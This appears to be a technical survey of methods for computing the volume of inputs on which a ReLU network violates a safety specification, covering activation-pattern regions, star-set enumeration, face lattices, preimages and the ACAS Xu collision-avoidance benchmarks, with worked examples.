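# Measuring how much of a ReLU network's input space violates a specification by enumerating regions and adding their volumes

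## ReLU networks, linear regions and the volume of violating inputs

A ReLU network is a neural network built from affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Engineers use these networks as classifiers and controllers. For a controller, they often want a guarantee that covers every input in some range, such as that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Formal verification of neural networks tries to prove or refute such guarantees, and most of its tools only determine whether the guarantee holds. One can also measure how much of the input range violates it. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, so one can cut the input range into those pieces, find the part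 of each piece where the network breaks the guarantee, and add up the volumes.

### One affine function for each activation pattern

A network with $L$ hidden layers takes an input vector $x$, sets $h_0 = x$, and computes for each hidden layer $\ell$

$$z_\ell = A_\ell h_{\ell-1} + c_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \max(0, z_\ell),$$

where the maximum acts on each entry separately. The output is $y = A_{L+1} h_L + c_{L+1}$. Training sets the matrices $A_\ell$ (the weights) and the vectors $c_\ell$ (the biases). Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. The maximum is the only step that is not affine, and it does one of two things to a neuron: it passes $z$ through unchanged if $z$ is at least 0 (the neuron is on), or it outputs 0 (the neuron is off). The activation pattern $s$ of an input is the list of these on and off states for all hidden neurons.

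Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. One replaces each ReLU by the identity where the pattern has a 1 and by the constant 0 where it has a 0, a step that *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses in its analysis of verification. In matrix form, let $D_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then $h_\ell = D_\ell z_\ell$, and the whole network collapses to $W_s x + b_s$ with

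$$W_s = A_{L+1} D_L A_L \cdots D_1 A_1,$$

while $b_s$ collects the biases as they pass through the same matrices.

This affine function agrees with the network only at inputs that have the pattern $s$, so we next find where those inputs lie. In the first hidden layer, each $z$ is an affine function of $x$, so the condition that a neuron is on is one linear inequality in $x$. On the inputs that satisfy all the first-layer inequalities, the values entering the second layer are also affine in $x$, so their signs give linear inequalities too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write out this induction. It yields one inequality per hidden neuron, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) also proves. The intersection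 of these half-spaces is a convex polyhedron, and inside a bounded input box it is a polytope, which is the linear region of $s$.

Stargalla and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and no biases. The first layer applies ReLU to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. The second takes the three results $p, q, r$ and applies ReLU to $-p+q-r$, $q$ and $r$. The output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. They count a neuron as on only if $z$ is strictly positive, and the labels here do the same; at $z = 0$ the ReLU outputs 0 under either convention. The pattern 110110 requires $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ in the first layer, which then outputs $(x_1, x_2, 0)$. In the second layer it requires $x_2 > x_1$, so on the wedge $0 < x_1 < x_2$ the network's output is $(x_2 - x_1) - x_2 = -x_1$. Six neurons allow 64 patterns in principle,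 but only seven occur, and two of those occur only on half-lines, which have no area.

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some of which merge neighbouring pieces that share one affine function. In their example, three of the full-dimensional pieces output $-x_2$ and together fill a 225-degree sector, which is not convex. The definition by activation pattern is convenient for computing volumes because it makes every piece convex. It does not reduce accuracy, since the total violating volume is the same whether one measures two neighbours separately or as one piece.

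A network with $n$ hidden neurons has at most $2^n$ activation patterns, and so at most $2^n$ linear regions. For 300 neurons this bound is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but trained networks have far fewer regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which the number of regions typically grew as a polynomial in the number of ReLUs, with degree equal to the input dimension. For five inputs and 300 neurons, that suggests on the order of $300^5$, or $2.4 \times 10^{12}$, regions over the whole input space, ignoring any constant factor. A specification usually concerns only a small part of that space.

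### The violating region and the sum

A specification has two parts here: a box $B$ of inputs, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and a set of unsafe outputs

$$U = \{\, y : C y \le d \,\},$$

in which each row of the matrix $C$ and the vector $d$ is one linear inequality. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem the other way round, as the claim that every input in one set leads to an output in a second, safe set. The unsafe set is the complement of that second set, and it is the more useful object when the aim is to measure failures.

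On the linear region of $s$ the output is $W_s x + b_s$. An input there is violating exactly when $C(W_s x + b_s) \le d$, which rearranges to $(C W_s)\,x \le d - C b_s$: more linear inequalities in $x$. Write $R_s$ for the linear region. The violating region of $s$ is then

$$P_s = \{\, x \in B \cap R_s : C(W_s x + b_s) \le d \,\},$$

a polytope cut out by the box, the neurons and the specification together. Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the regions cover the box and share at most boundaries, which have no volume. Hence

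$$\text{violation volume} = \sum_s \operatorname{vol}(P_s), \qquad \text{violation rate} = \frac{\sum_s \operatorname{vol}(P_s)}{\operatorname{vol}(B)}.$$

Suppose the input box for the two-input network above is the square from $-1$ to $1$ in both inputs, and an output of $-\tfrac12$ or less is unsafe. On the wedge $0 < x_1 < x_2$ the output is $-x_1$, so the violating region is the triangle with $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$ and $x_1 < x_2 \le 1$, whose area is $\tfrac18$. On the neighbouring wedge $0 < x_2 \le x_1$ the output is $-x_2$, and the mirror-image triangle adds another $\tfrac18$. The other five activation patterns contain no violating inputs. The violation volume is therefore $\tfrac14$, and since the box has area 4, the violation rate is 6.25%. As a direct check, the network computes $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$, which is at most $-\tfrac12$ exactly when both inputs are at least $\tfrac12$,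 so the violating set is a square of side $\tfrac12$ that the activation patterns cut along its diagonal.

Some unsafe sets are not polyhedra. For example, the specification "advise a strong right turn" fails whenever any other advisory scores better, so the unsafe set is a union of overlapping half-spaces. Adding volumes then requires first cutting the union into non-overlapping pieces.

### Polytopes as inequalities or corners, and linear programs

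The derivation delivers each violating region as a list of inequalities. The name for a polytope in this form is an H-polytope, after the half-spaces. A V-polytope is one stored as the list of its vertices, or corners, and it consists of every point in their convex hull. The two descriptions can differ enormously in size. A box in five dimensions has 10 inequalities and 32 corners, while a box in 100 dimensions has 200 inequalities and $2^{100}$ corners. (Some methods use a third form, the star set, which keeps a polytope and an affine map side by side.)

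Most computations on H-polytopes use linear programs. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear function $w^\top x$ over the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The simplex method is the classic way to solve one, and it also determines whether any such point exists. If none does, the pattern has no inputs in the box, or none that violate the specification, so its term in the sum is zero. The minimum and maximum of a neuron's $z$ over a region show whether $z$ keeps one sign there or takes both, in which case the region must be split. A linear program returns a point or an extreme value but cannot compute the region's volume, which may be extremely small even when the region contains a feasible point.

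### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A typical verifier searches for one input that violates the specification. If it proves that none exists, the specification holds and the violation rate is zero. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample and stops, without measuring how much of the input space violates the specification. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks that both fail verification, one with a small pocket of violations around the counterexample and the other with violations spread widely over the input range.

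Much the same group measured violation rates a year earlier in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). They tested one property on three networks, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. All three violate it, but their violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% give a basis for choosing between them that the identical verdicts don't. The paper restricts inputs to a fine grid and defines the rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of all inputs in the box. On a continuous box both counts are infinite, so volumes replace them. Either way, the rate is the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the box violates the specification. For another distribution, such as a Gaussian, one adds the probabilities of the violating regions instead of their volumes.

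### The ACAS Xu networks

Almost every method for measuring violation volume has been tested on the same set of networks, which come from ACAS Xu, the version of an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design of ACAS Xu stored the advice for each encounter in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, too large to fit easily in certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made these networks a benchmark in *Reluplex*, a paper named after their verifier. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) still calls the set standard.

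Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder aircraft, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship), and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons follow. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best action. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2.7, for example, is for the second previous advisory and the seventh time value.

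Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, and properties 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. Their definitions leave some inputs without an upper or lower limit. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give ranges that make each input region a bounded box: distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and angles between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

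| Property | Encounter | Input limits | The network fails if | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intruder far away and much slower | Distance at least 55,947.691 ft; ownship speed at least 1,145 ft/s; intruder speed at most 60 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" has the highest (worst) score | Fails on 35 of 36 networks |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, coming closer | Distance 1,500–1,800 ft; angle within 0.06 rad of straight ahead; relative heading at least 3.10 rad; speeds at least 980 and 960 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest (best) score | Holds on all 42 networks |
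| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Distance and angle as in 3; relative heading exactly 0; ownship speed at least 1,000 ft/s, intruder speed 700–800 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest (best) score | Holds on all 42 networks |

In each case the unsafe set is a polyhedron with four inequalities, one for each comparison between "clear of conflict" and another advisory. A violating region for property 2 therefore has up to 314 inequalities in five variables: 300 from the neurons, 10 from the box and 4 from the specification. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at 0, so its input box has zero five-dimensional volume, and a violation rate makes sense only over the four free inputs.

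Properties 3 and 4 hold on every network tested, so their violation rates on those networks are zero, and property 2 is the one with a violating volume to measure. Katz and colleagues note that the property 2 failures later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The 2023 paper on violation counting gives a slightly different tally, with property 2 failing on 34 of the 45 networks. The input box for property 2 covers only about 0.02% of the full input range by volume, and a violation rate of 3% means 3% of that box.

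For network 2.7, Marzari and colleagues estimated in 2023, with at least 99% confidence, that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the property 2 box violates the property. A verifier would return only one violating point. The intervals they list for five of the networks all overlap, so we cannot tell from them which of the five violates the property least. Their exact counter, which repeatedly splits the box in half, ran for 24 hours on each of these networks without finishing.

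### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a violating input exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. Marzari and colleagues showed in 2023 that this construction matches satisfying assignments with violating inputs one to one. Counting the violating inputs is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which makes it #P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. Their theorem applies to inputs on a finite grid and uses the count in place of the volume. Listing the linear regions does not avoid the difficulty, since Stargalla and colleagues proved that merely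 counting them is #P-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and every exact method for computing the violation volume takes exponential time in the worst case. However, the 3-SAT construction uses one network input for each logical variable, so the hardness it establishes comes from networks with many inputs, while the ACAS Xu networks have only five.

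## Enumerating regions with star sets

An ACAS Xu network has $2^{300}$ possible activation patterns, but nearly all of them contain no input. An enumeration can skip the empty ones by starting from the whole input box, pushing it through the network one layer at a time, and cutting a piece only when a neuron's pre-activation takes both signs on it. Each piece that reaches the output layer then corresponds to one linear region. After the first layer, the box is a five-dimensional sheet inside a 50-dimensional space, and later layers bend and flatten it further, but the volume we want is in the input space. A star set represents a polytope in both spaces at once.

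### Centre, basis and predicate

A star set has a centre $v_0$, a matrix $V$ whose columns are the basis vectors, and a predicate, which is a polytope of permitted coefficients $\alpha$:

$$\Theta = \{\, v_0 + V\alpha \;:\; G\alpha \le g \,\}.$$

A star set can represent any bounded polytope. For an input box, the centre is the midpoint, each basis vector points along one axis and has half the box's width along that axis as its length, and the predicate is $-1 \le \alpha_j \le 1$ for every $j$. An ACAS Xu box therefore has five coefficients and ten rows in $G$. Engineers first used star sets to verify large linear systems. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) applied them to ReLU networks.

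Propagation through a network needs two operations, and both are cheap on a star set. The affine part of layer $\ell$ sends a vector $h$ to $A_\ell h + c_\ell$. Applied to every point of the set, this gives

$$A_\ell (v_0 + V\alpha) + c_\ell = (A_\ell v_0 + c_\ell) + (A_\ell V)\,\alpha .$$

The result is another star set with a new centre $A_\ell v_0 + c_\ell$, a new basis $A_\ell V$, and the same predicate, since nothing in the calculation touches the condition on $\alpha$. The other operation is a cut by a half-space $w^\top z \le t$. Substituting $z = v_0 + V\alpha$ turns the condition into

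$$(w^\top V)\,\alpha \le t - w^\top v_0 ,$$

which is one more row for $G$ and $g$. Here the centre and the basis stay as they were. A star set is empty exactly when its predicate is empty, so a single linear program can test it.

Cutting an H-polytope is just as easy, but applying an affine layer to it is hard. Its inequalities are written in the old coordinates, and one can't simply solve for those when the weight matrix isn't square or collapses a dimension. The usual workaround, which star sets don't need during propagation, is to convert the inequalities to vertices, map the vertices through the layer, and convert back. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* that both conversions require a lot of computation.

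The number of coefficients also stays fixed. After a hidden layer of 50 neurons, the basis matrix has 50 rows but still only five columns, one for each network input. Every linear program in the enumeration therefore has five variables, however wide the layers are.

### From the input box to the violating regions

The exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues starts with one star set, the input box, and does the following for each set that enters a hidden layer:

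1. Apply the layer's weights and biases, which gives a new centre and basis.
2. For each neuron $i$, find the smallest and the largest value of $z_i$ over the set. Since $z_i$ is entry $i$ of $v_0 + V\alpha$, this means minimizing and maximizing a linear function over the predicate.
3. If the smallest value is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the set, and the set stays as it is. If the largest value is at most 0, the neuron is off throughout, and the algorithm replaces entry $i$ of the centre and row $i$ of the basis with zeros.
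4. If $z_i$ takes both signs, the neuron is unstable and the set splits. One copy gains the row for $z_i \ge 0$ and is otherwise unchanged. The other gains the row for $z_i \le 0$, and its entry $i$ becomes zero as in step 3.

Every set from one neuron goes to the next neuron, and every set from one layer goes to the next layer. The order of the neurons within a layer affects the intermediate sets but not the final ones. The pieces with $z_i = 0$ may go to either copy or to both, because they have no volume.

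In the published pseudocode, step 2 runs once for each set that enters the layer. The ranges it finds can be out of date by the time the algorithm reaches a later neuron, because a neuron that was unstable on the original set may have only one sign on a piece of that set. Splitting that piece anyway produces an empty copy, which doesn't change the total volume. An emptiness test removes it.

The output layer has no ReLU, so each set undergoes one last affine step there. What remains is to intersect it with the unsafe set $U = \{y : Cy \le d\}$. By the rule for cuts, that adds the rows

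$$(C V)\,\alpha \le d - C v_0$$

to the predicate, one for each inequality of the specification. If the enlarged predicate is empty, the region contains no violating input. If it isn't, the algorithm has found a violating region.

The final predicate already locates that region in the input box. An input starts as $v_0 + V\alpha$, where $v_0$ and $V$ are the centre and basis of the input box. Each layer replaces the centre and basis but leaves the input's coefficients $\alpha$ unchanged, so a cut made at any hidden layer is a condition on the same $\alpha$ that described the input at the start. The final predicate therefore holds for exactly those coefficients whose inputs follow this activation pattern and produce an unsafe output. Substituting these coefficients into the original centre and basis gives the violating region in input coordinates. Tran and colleagues state as a theorem that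 the union of these regions, over all non-empty final predicates, is the complete set of inputs that violate the specification.

Because the input and output sets share coefficients, the algorithm can recover the unsafe input region without running the network backwards. The unsafe outputs alone would not be enough, since a layer with off neurons discards information and very different inputs can produce the same output.

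The coefficients can stand in for inputs only if different coefficients give different inputs, which holds when the basis vectors of the input set are linearly independent. A box with positive width in every direction satisfies this condition. ACAS Xu property 4 fixes the relative heading, so one leaves out its basis vector, and the predicate then has four variables, one for each free input.

### A small network on the unit square

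Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

The input box is the unit square, and an output of at least $\tfrac12$ is unsafe. As a star set, the square has centre $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, basis vectors $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$, and the predicate $-1 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 1$. The affine part of the hidden layer moves the centre to $(0,0)$ and turns the basis vectors into $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so that

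$$z_1 = \tfrac12(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2), \qquad z_2 = \tfrac12(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2).$$

Over the predicate, $z_1$ ranges from $-1$ at $\alpha = (-1,-1)$ to $1$ at $\alpha = (1,1)$, so the first neuron is unstable and the set splits into two copies. The "on" copy gains the constraint $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$. The "off" copy gains $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, and the first entries of its centre and both basis vectors become 0.

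For the second neuron, $z_2$ reaches $-1$ at $\alpha = (-1, 1)$ and $1$ at $\alpha = (1,-1)$. Both points lie on the line $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0$, where the two copies meet, so $z_2$ takes both signs on each copy. Each copy therefore splits again, giving four sets, one for each activation pattern. The output layer sums the two entries, and the unsafe condition $y \ge \tfrac12$ adds one last row to each predicate. In the table, the pattern 10 means the first neuron is on and the second is off, and the corners are in input coordinates, with $x_j = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha_j$.

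| Pattern | Corners of the linear region | Output on the region | Row added by the unsafe set | Corners of the violating region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (½, ½), (1, 0), (1, 1) | $2x_1 - 1$ | $\alpha_1 \ge \tfrac12$ | (¾, ¼), (1, 0), (1, 1), (¾, ¾) |
| 10 | (½, ½), (1, 1), (0, 1) | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 1$ | (¾, ¾), (1, 1), (½, 1) |
| 01 | (½, ½), (0, 0), (1, 0) | $x_1 - x_2$ | $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 1$ | (½, 0), (1, 0), (¾, ¼) |
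| 00 | (½, ½), (0, 0), (0, 1) | $0$ | $0 \ge \tfrac12$ | none |

The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles. The violating set consists of a quadrilateral on the right and two triangles, one at the top and one at the bottom. For the pattern 00, both basis vectors are zero at the output layer, so the last row is $0 \ge \tfrac12$, which no coefficients satisfy. For the pattern 11, the last row is $\alpha_1 \ge \tfrac12$, which is $x_1 \ge \tfrac34$ in input coordinates.

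Tran and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm that avoids splitting and keeps a single star set however many neurons are unstable. It introduces a new coefficient for the output of each unstable neuron and confines it to a triangle around the ReLU function. If the neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, the new coefficient must be at least 0, at least $z$, and at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. In the same example network, both neurons range from $-1$ to $1$, so the upper limits are $(z_1+1)/2$ and $(z_2+1)/2$. Their sum is $1 + \tfrac12\alpha_1$, which is at least $\tfrac12$ everywhere on the square. The approximate set therefore cannot rule out a violation at any input, although no input with $x_1 < \tfrac12$ violates the specification. Its predicate also has four variables, two of which do not describe inputs, and it no longer gives the violating region. The triangle is useful for proving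 that a network is safe, where an overestimate does no harm, but measuring the violating region exactly requires splitting.

### What drives the work

A stable neuron, which keeps one sign over the whole set, causes no split and adds no row to the predicate, since its inequality already holds everywhere on the set. The number of sets therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on both the network and the size of the input box. If we restrict the small network to inputs with $x_1$ between ¾ and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and ¼, $z_1$ still takes both signs but $z_2$ stays between ½ and 1, so the enumeration ends with two sets instead of four.

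In the worst case, every set splits at every neuron, so a network with $N$ neurons produces $2^N$ sets, one for each activation pattern. Tran and colleagues show that each final predicate then has $N + p + s$ rows, where $p$ is the number of inequalities in the input set and $s$ the number in the specification. Wide layers are a particular problem. According to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which adapts star sets to images, a single ReLU layer can split one set into as many as $2^m$ when the image has $m$ pixels. The paper identifies finding where the splits occur as the crucial task.

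That task accounts for most of the linear programs. Finding the exact range of every neuron takes two linear programs per neuron, so each set that enters an ACAS Xu layer can require 100, and the number of sets grows from layer to layer. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of linear programs with a quick estimate. Each $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so the separate range of each coefficient gives a bound on $z_i$ using only additions and multiplications. The estimate ignores every row of the predicate that ties two coefficients together, so its range may be too wide but never too narrow. If that range has only one sign, the neuron is stable and needs no linear program. The estimate can miss stable neurons, as the small network shows. On the set with pattern 11, the conditions $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1 \ge -\alpha_2$ force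 $\alpha_1$ to be at least 0. A later neuron with $z = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ would be stable there, but the estimate from $0 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1$ gives a range from $-1$ to $2$, so a linear program would still be needed to determine its sign.

After a split, the two copies can be processed independently on separate processors. Within each layer, the star algorithm distributes the incoming sets over the available processors and collects the results before the next layer begins. Yang and colleagues found that in Python this copies the main process's memory at every layer, which adds serious overhead when there are many sets. They therefore also describe a version that propagates the sets together up to a chosen layer and then gives each set its own process for the rest of the network, so the copying happens only once.

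*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends the splitting scheme to several other piecewise linear activation functions. One is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant $\gamma$ instead of setting them to 0. For this function, the algorithm multiplies entry $i$ of the "off" copy's centre and row $i$ of its basis by $\gamma$. Everything else, including the role of the predicate, stays the same.

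### Older propagation with inequalities, and methods that keep the corners

The star algorithm replaced methods that worked on ordinary polytopes. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, propagated H-polytopes through a network one layer at a time. For each incoming polytope, their algorithm loops over all $2^n$ on/off combinations of the layer's $n$ neurons, writes down the inequalities for each, and computes the outputs. They tested it on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, which gives 128 combinations per polytope in each layer. The final output set had 1,250 polytopes. A layer of 50 neurons has about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ combinations per polytope, almost all of them empty, so looping over them is impractical. Processing one neuron at a time avoids this because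 empty pieces are dropped before they can split again.

Tran, Musau and colleagues made that change in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019), while still using ordinary polytopes. Their algorithm computes the set of all possible outputs, so it can save work by deleting pieces that add no new output, but these deletions would make a volume calculation wrong. After each split, the algorithm checks whether the flattened "off" piece lies inside the "on" piece, and if so it deletes the "off" piece. In the small network, the values of $(z_1, z_2)$ fill a diamond with corners at $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$. At the first neuron, the left half of the diamond collapses onto the vertical line segment that bounds the right half, so the algorithm deletes it. At the second neuron, the lower part of what remains collapses onto an edge of the upper part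 and is deleted too. The remaining triangle is the exact set of values that $(h_1, h_2)$ can take, but it comes from the pattern 11 alone, and two of the three violating regions are gone. To measure violations, an enumeration has to keep every region, even when its outputs duplicate those of another.

Tran and colleagues report that their exact star algorithm was more than 70 times faster on ACAS Xu than the method using ordinary polytopes. The linear programs that replaced the conversions still take time, and a second family of methods avoids both by storing the corners of each polytope. These methods check whether a neuron is unstable by computing $z_i$ at every corner. Since $z_i$ is linear on the polytope, its smallest and largest values occur at corners, so the neuron is unstable exactly when $z_i$ is positive at some corners and negative at others.

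When the neuron is unstable, the cut creates new corners on the edges that connect a positive corner to a negative one. If the values at the two ends are $a$ and $b$, the new corner lies a fraction $-a/(b-a)$ of the way from the first end to the second. In the small network, the region with pattern 11 has corners $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with outputs 0, 1 and 1. The unsafe limit of ½ therefore cuts two of its edges at their midpoints, $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$. These midpoints and the two unsafe corners form the quadrilateral in the table.

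This requires knowing which corners share an edge. Yang and colleagues record this in a face lattice, which lists all the faces of a polytope (corners, edges, two-dimensional faces and so on) and which faces contain which. An affine layer moves the corners but leaves the lattice unchanged. When a cut crosses a face, it creates a new face of one dimension less, and the new faces contain one another in the same way as the crossed faces did, so the rules for updating the lattice are simple.

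Their method keeps the polytope in the input space, along with a matrix $M$ and a vector $d'$ that map it to the current layer. To apply a neuron's cut, it rewrites the cut in input coordinates. This is effectively a star set with basis $M$, centre $d'$ and the input polytope as its predicate, except that the predicate is a list of corners and faces instead of a list of inequalities. Because the polytopes stay in the input space, cutting the final ones with the unsafe half-spaces gives the violating regions directly. For ACAS Xu network 1.2 and property 2, this gave a union of 104 polytopes. Some ways of computing a volume need the corners, which this representation already includes.

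The drawback is that the face lattice grows quickly with dimension. A box in $d$ dimensions has $3^d$ faces, counting the box itself, which is 243 for the five ACAS Xu inputs but about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the face lattice becomes complicated for high-dimensional polytopes. With five inputs, the method can still be faster than using star sets. In their tests, which allowed five hours per network, the face-lattice method finished property 2 on all 45 networks, while the exact star algorithm ran out of time on 31 of them.

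*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) takes a similar vertex-based approach to image networks. It flattens an "off" piece by setting one coordinate of every corner to 0, and it uses a recursion that reduces repeated work on neurons whose cuts miss the set. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store only the corners and recover the edges when needed. Two corners do not share an edge if their midpoint is also a mixture of corners that leaves out at least one of the two. Checking this requires a small optimization problem for every pair, and a five-dimensional box has 496 pairs. One of their algorithms then simplifies the result by taking the convex hull of all the mapped points, which merges separate pieces and overestimates the output set. Another computes the output set exactly. Like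 the 2017 method, their approach is designed to compute the output set, so measuring a violation volume would also require storing the input that produced each mapped corner.

### The star tools, and which of them give a number

Several verification tools now include the exact star algorithm, but few of them measure the violating regions. NNV, a MATLAB toolbox that Tran and colleagues presented in 2020, returns "safe" or "unsafe". In the unsafe case, NNV's exact mode can also construct the complete set of violating inputs. That set is enough to calculate the volume, but users must do the calculation themselves. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Bak and colleagues made several engineering improvements to the exact method. Bak's tool, nnenum, also uses star sets, but like a typical verifier it stops at the first counterexample.

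StarV is a Python tool that Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV* (2025), describe as the first to give both a verdict and a quantitative result for such networks. It attaches a truncated Gaussian distribution to the coefficients of a star set, which makes the set a ProbStar, and adds up the probabilities of the unsafe pieces. Its exact mode, like NNV's, has to visit every region, and they attribute both tools' being slower than nnenum to this.

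*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of NNV, which retains the exact star method and extends the star format to videos, graphs and uncertain weights. One new format, VolumeStar, represents three-dimensional inputs such as medical scans and does not measure the volume of a region. NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode, which runs the network on sampled inputs to derive a statistical guarantee about its outputs, and a fairness score, which gives the proportion of inputs for which the tool can certify a fairness property. Neither result is a sum over violating regions, so obtaining a violation volume still requires a separate step to measure the predicates from an exact run.

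## Enumerating regions by activation pattern

An activation pattern determines both the inequalities that define its linear region and the affine function the network computes there. An enumeration can therefore list the patterns that occur and write down each polytope directly, without propagating sets through the network. The difficulty is finding those patterns, and methods differ mainly in where they look for the next one.

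### Backwards from the unsafe outputs

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) works backward from the network's output. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it, so the set of violating inputs is exactly the preimage of the unsafe set $U$ intersected with the input box. Since the network is a chain of layers, one can compute the preimage one layer at a time, starting with the last.

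An affine layer causes no trouble in this direction. If the current set is $\{v : Ev \le e\}$ and the layer computes $v = Ah + c$, substitution gives

$$(EA)\,h \le e - Ec,$$

which is a single polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. There is no matrix to invert, which was the awkward part of pushing H-polytopes forward. The splitting happens at the ReLU layers. For each on/off combination of a layer's $n$ neurons, let $D$ be its diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, as before. The preimage is the union, over all $2^n$ choices of $D$, of the sets

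$$\{\, z : E D z \le e,\;\; z_i \ge 0 \text{ if neuron } i \text{ is on},\;\; z_i \le 0 \text{ if it is off} \,\}.$$

The method then pulls each piece back through the preceding affine map and splits it again at the next ReLU layer, repeating until the pieces are polyhedra in the input space. Intersecting these with the box gives the violating regions, one per activation pattern. A similar but slightly longer formula covers residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output.

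In the earlier small network on the unit square, $y = h_1 + h_2$ and outputs of at least ½ are unsafe. Pulling the unsafe set back through the output layer gives the half-plane $h_1 + h_2 \ge \tfrac12$, which the ReLU layer splits into four pieces, one for each activation pattern. The piece for pattern 10 is $z_1 \ge \tfrac12$, $z_2 \le 0$. Substituting $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \ge \tfrac32$ and $x_1 \le x_2$, which inside the square is the triangle at the top. The piece for pattern 00 requires $0 \ge \tfrac12$, so it is empty, and the method discards it without examining any inputs.

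The advantage of working backwards is that the method discards combinations of late neurons that cannot produce an unsafe output before it reaches the early layers. The disadvantage is that it spends much of its time on hidden values that no input produces. In the two-layer example from Stargalla and colleagues, the first layer outputs $p = \max(0, x_1)$, $q = \max(0, x_2)$ and $r = \max(0, -x_2)$, and outputs of $-\tfrac12$ or less are unsafe. Pulling the unsafe set back through the second layer leaves a piece that contains the point $(p, q, r) = (\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac14)$, although $q$ and $r$ can never both be positive. The method cannot detect this conflict until it reaches the first layer.

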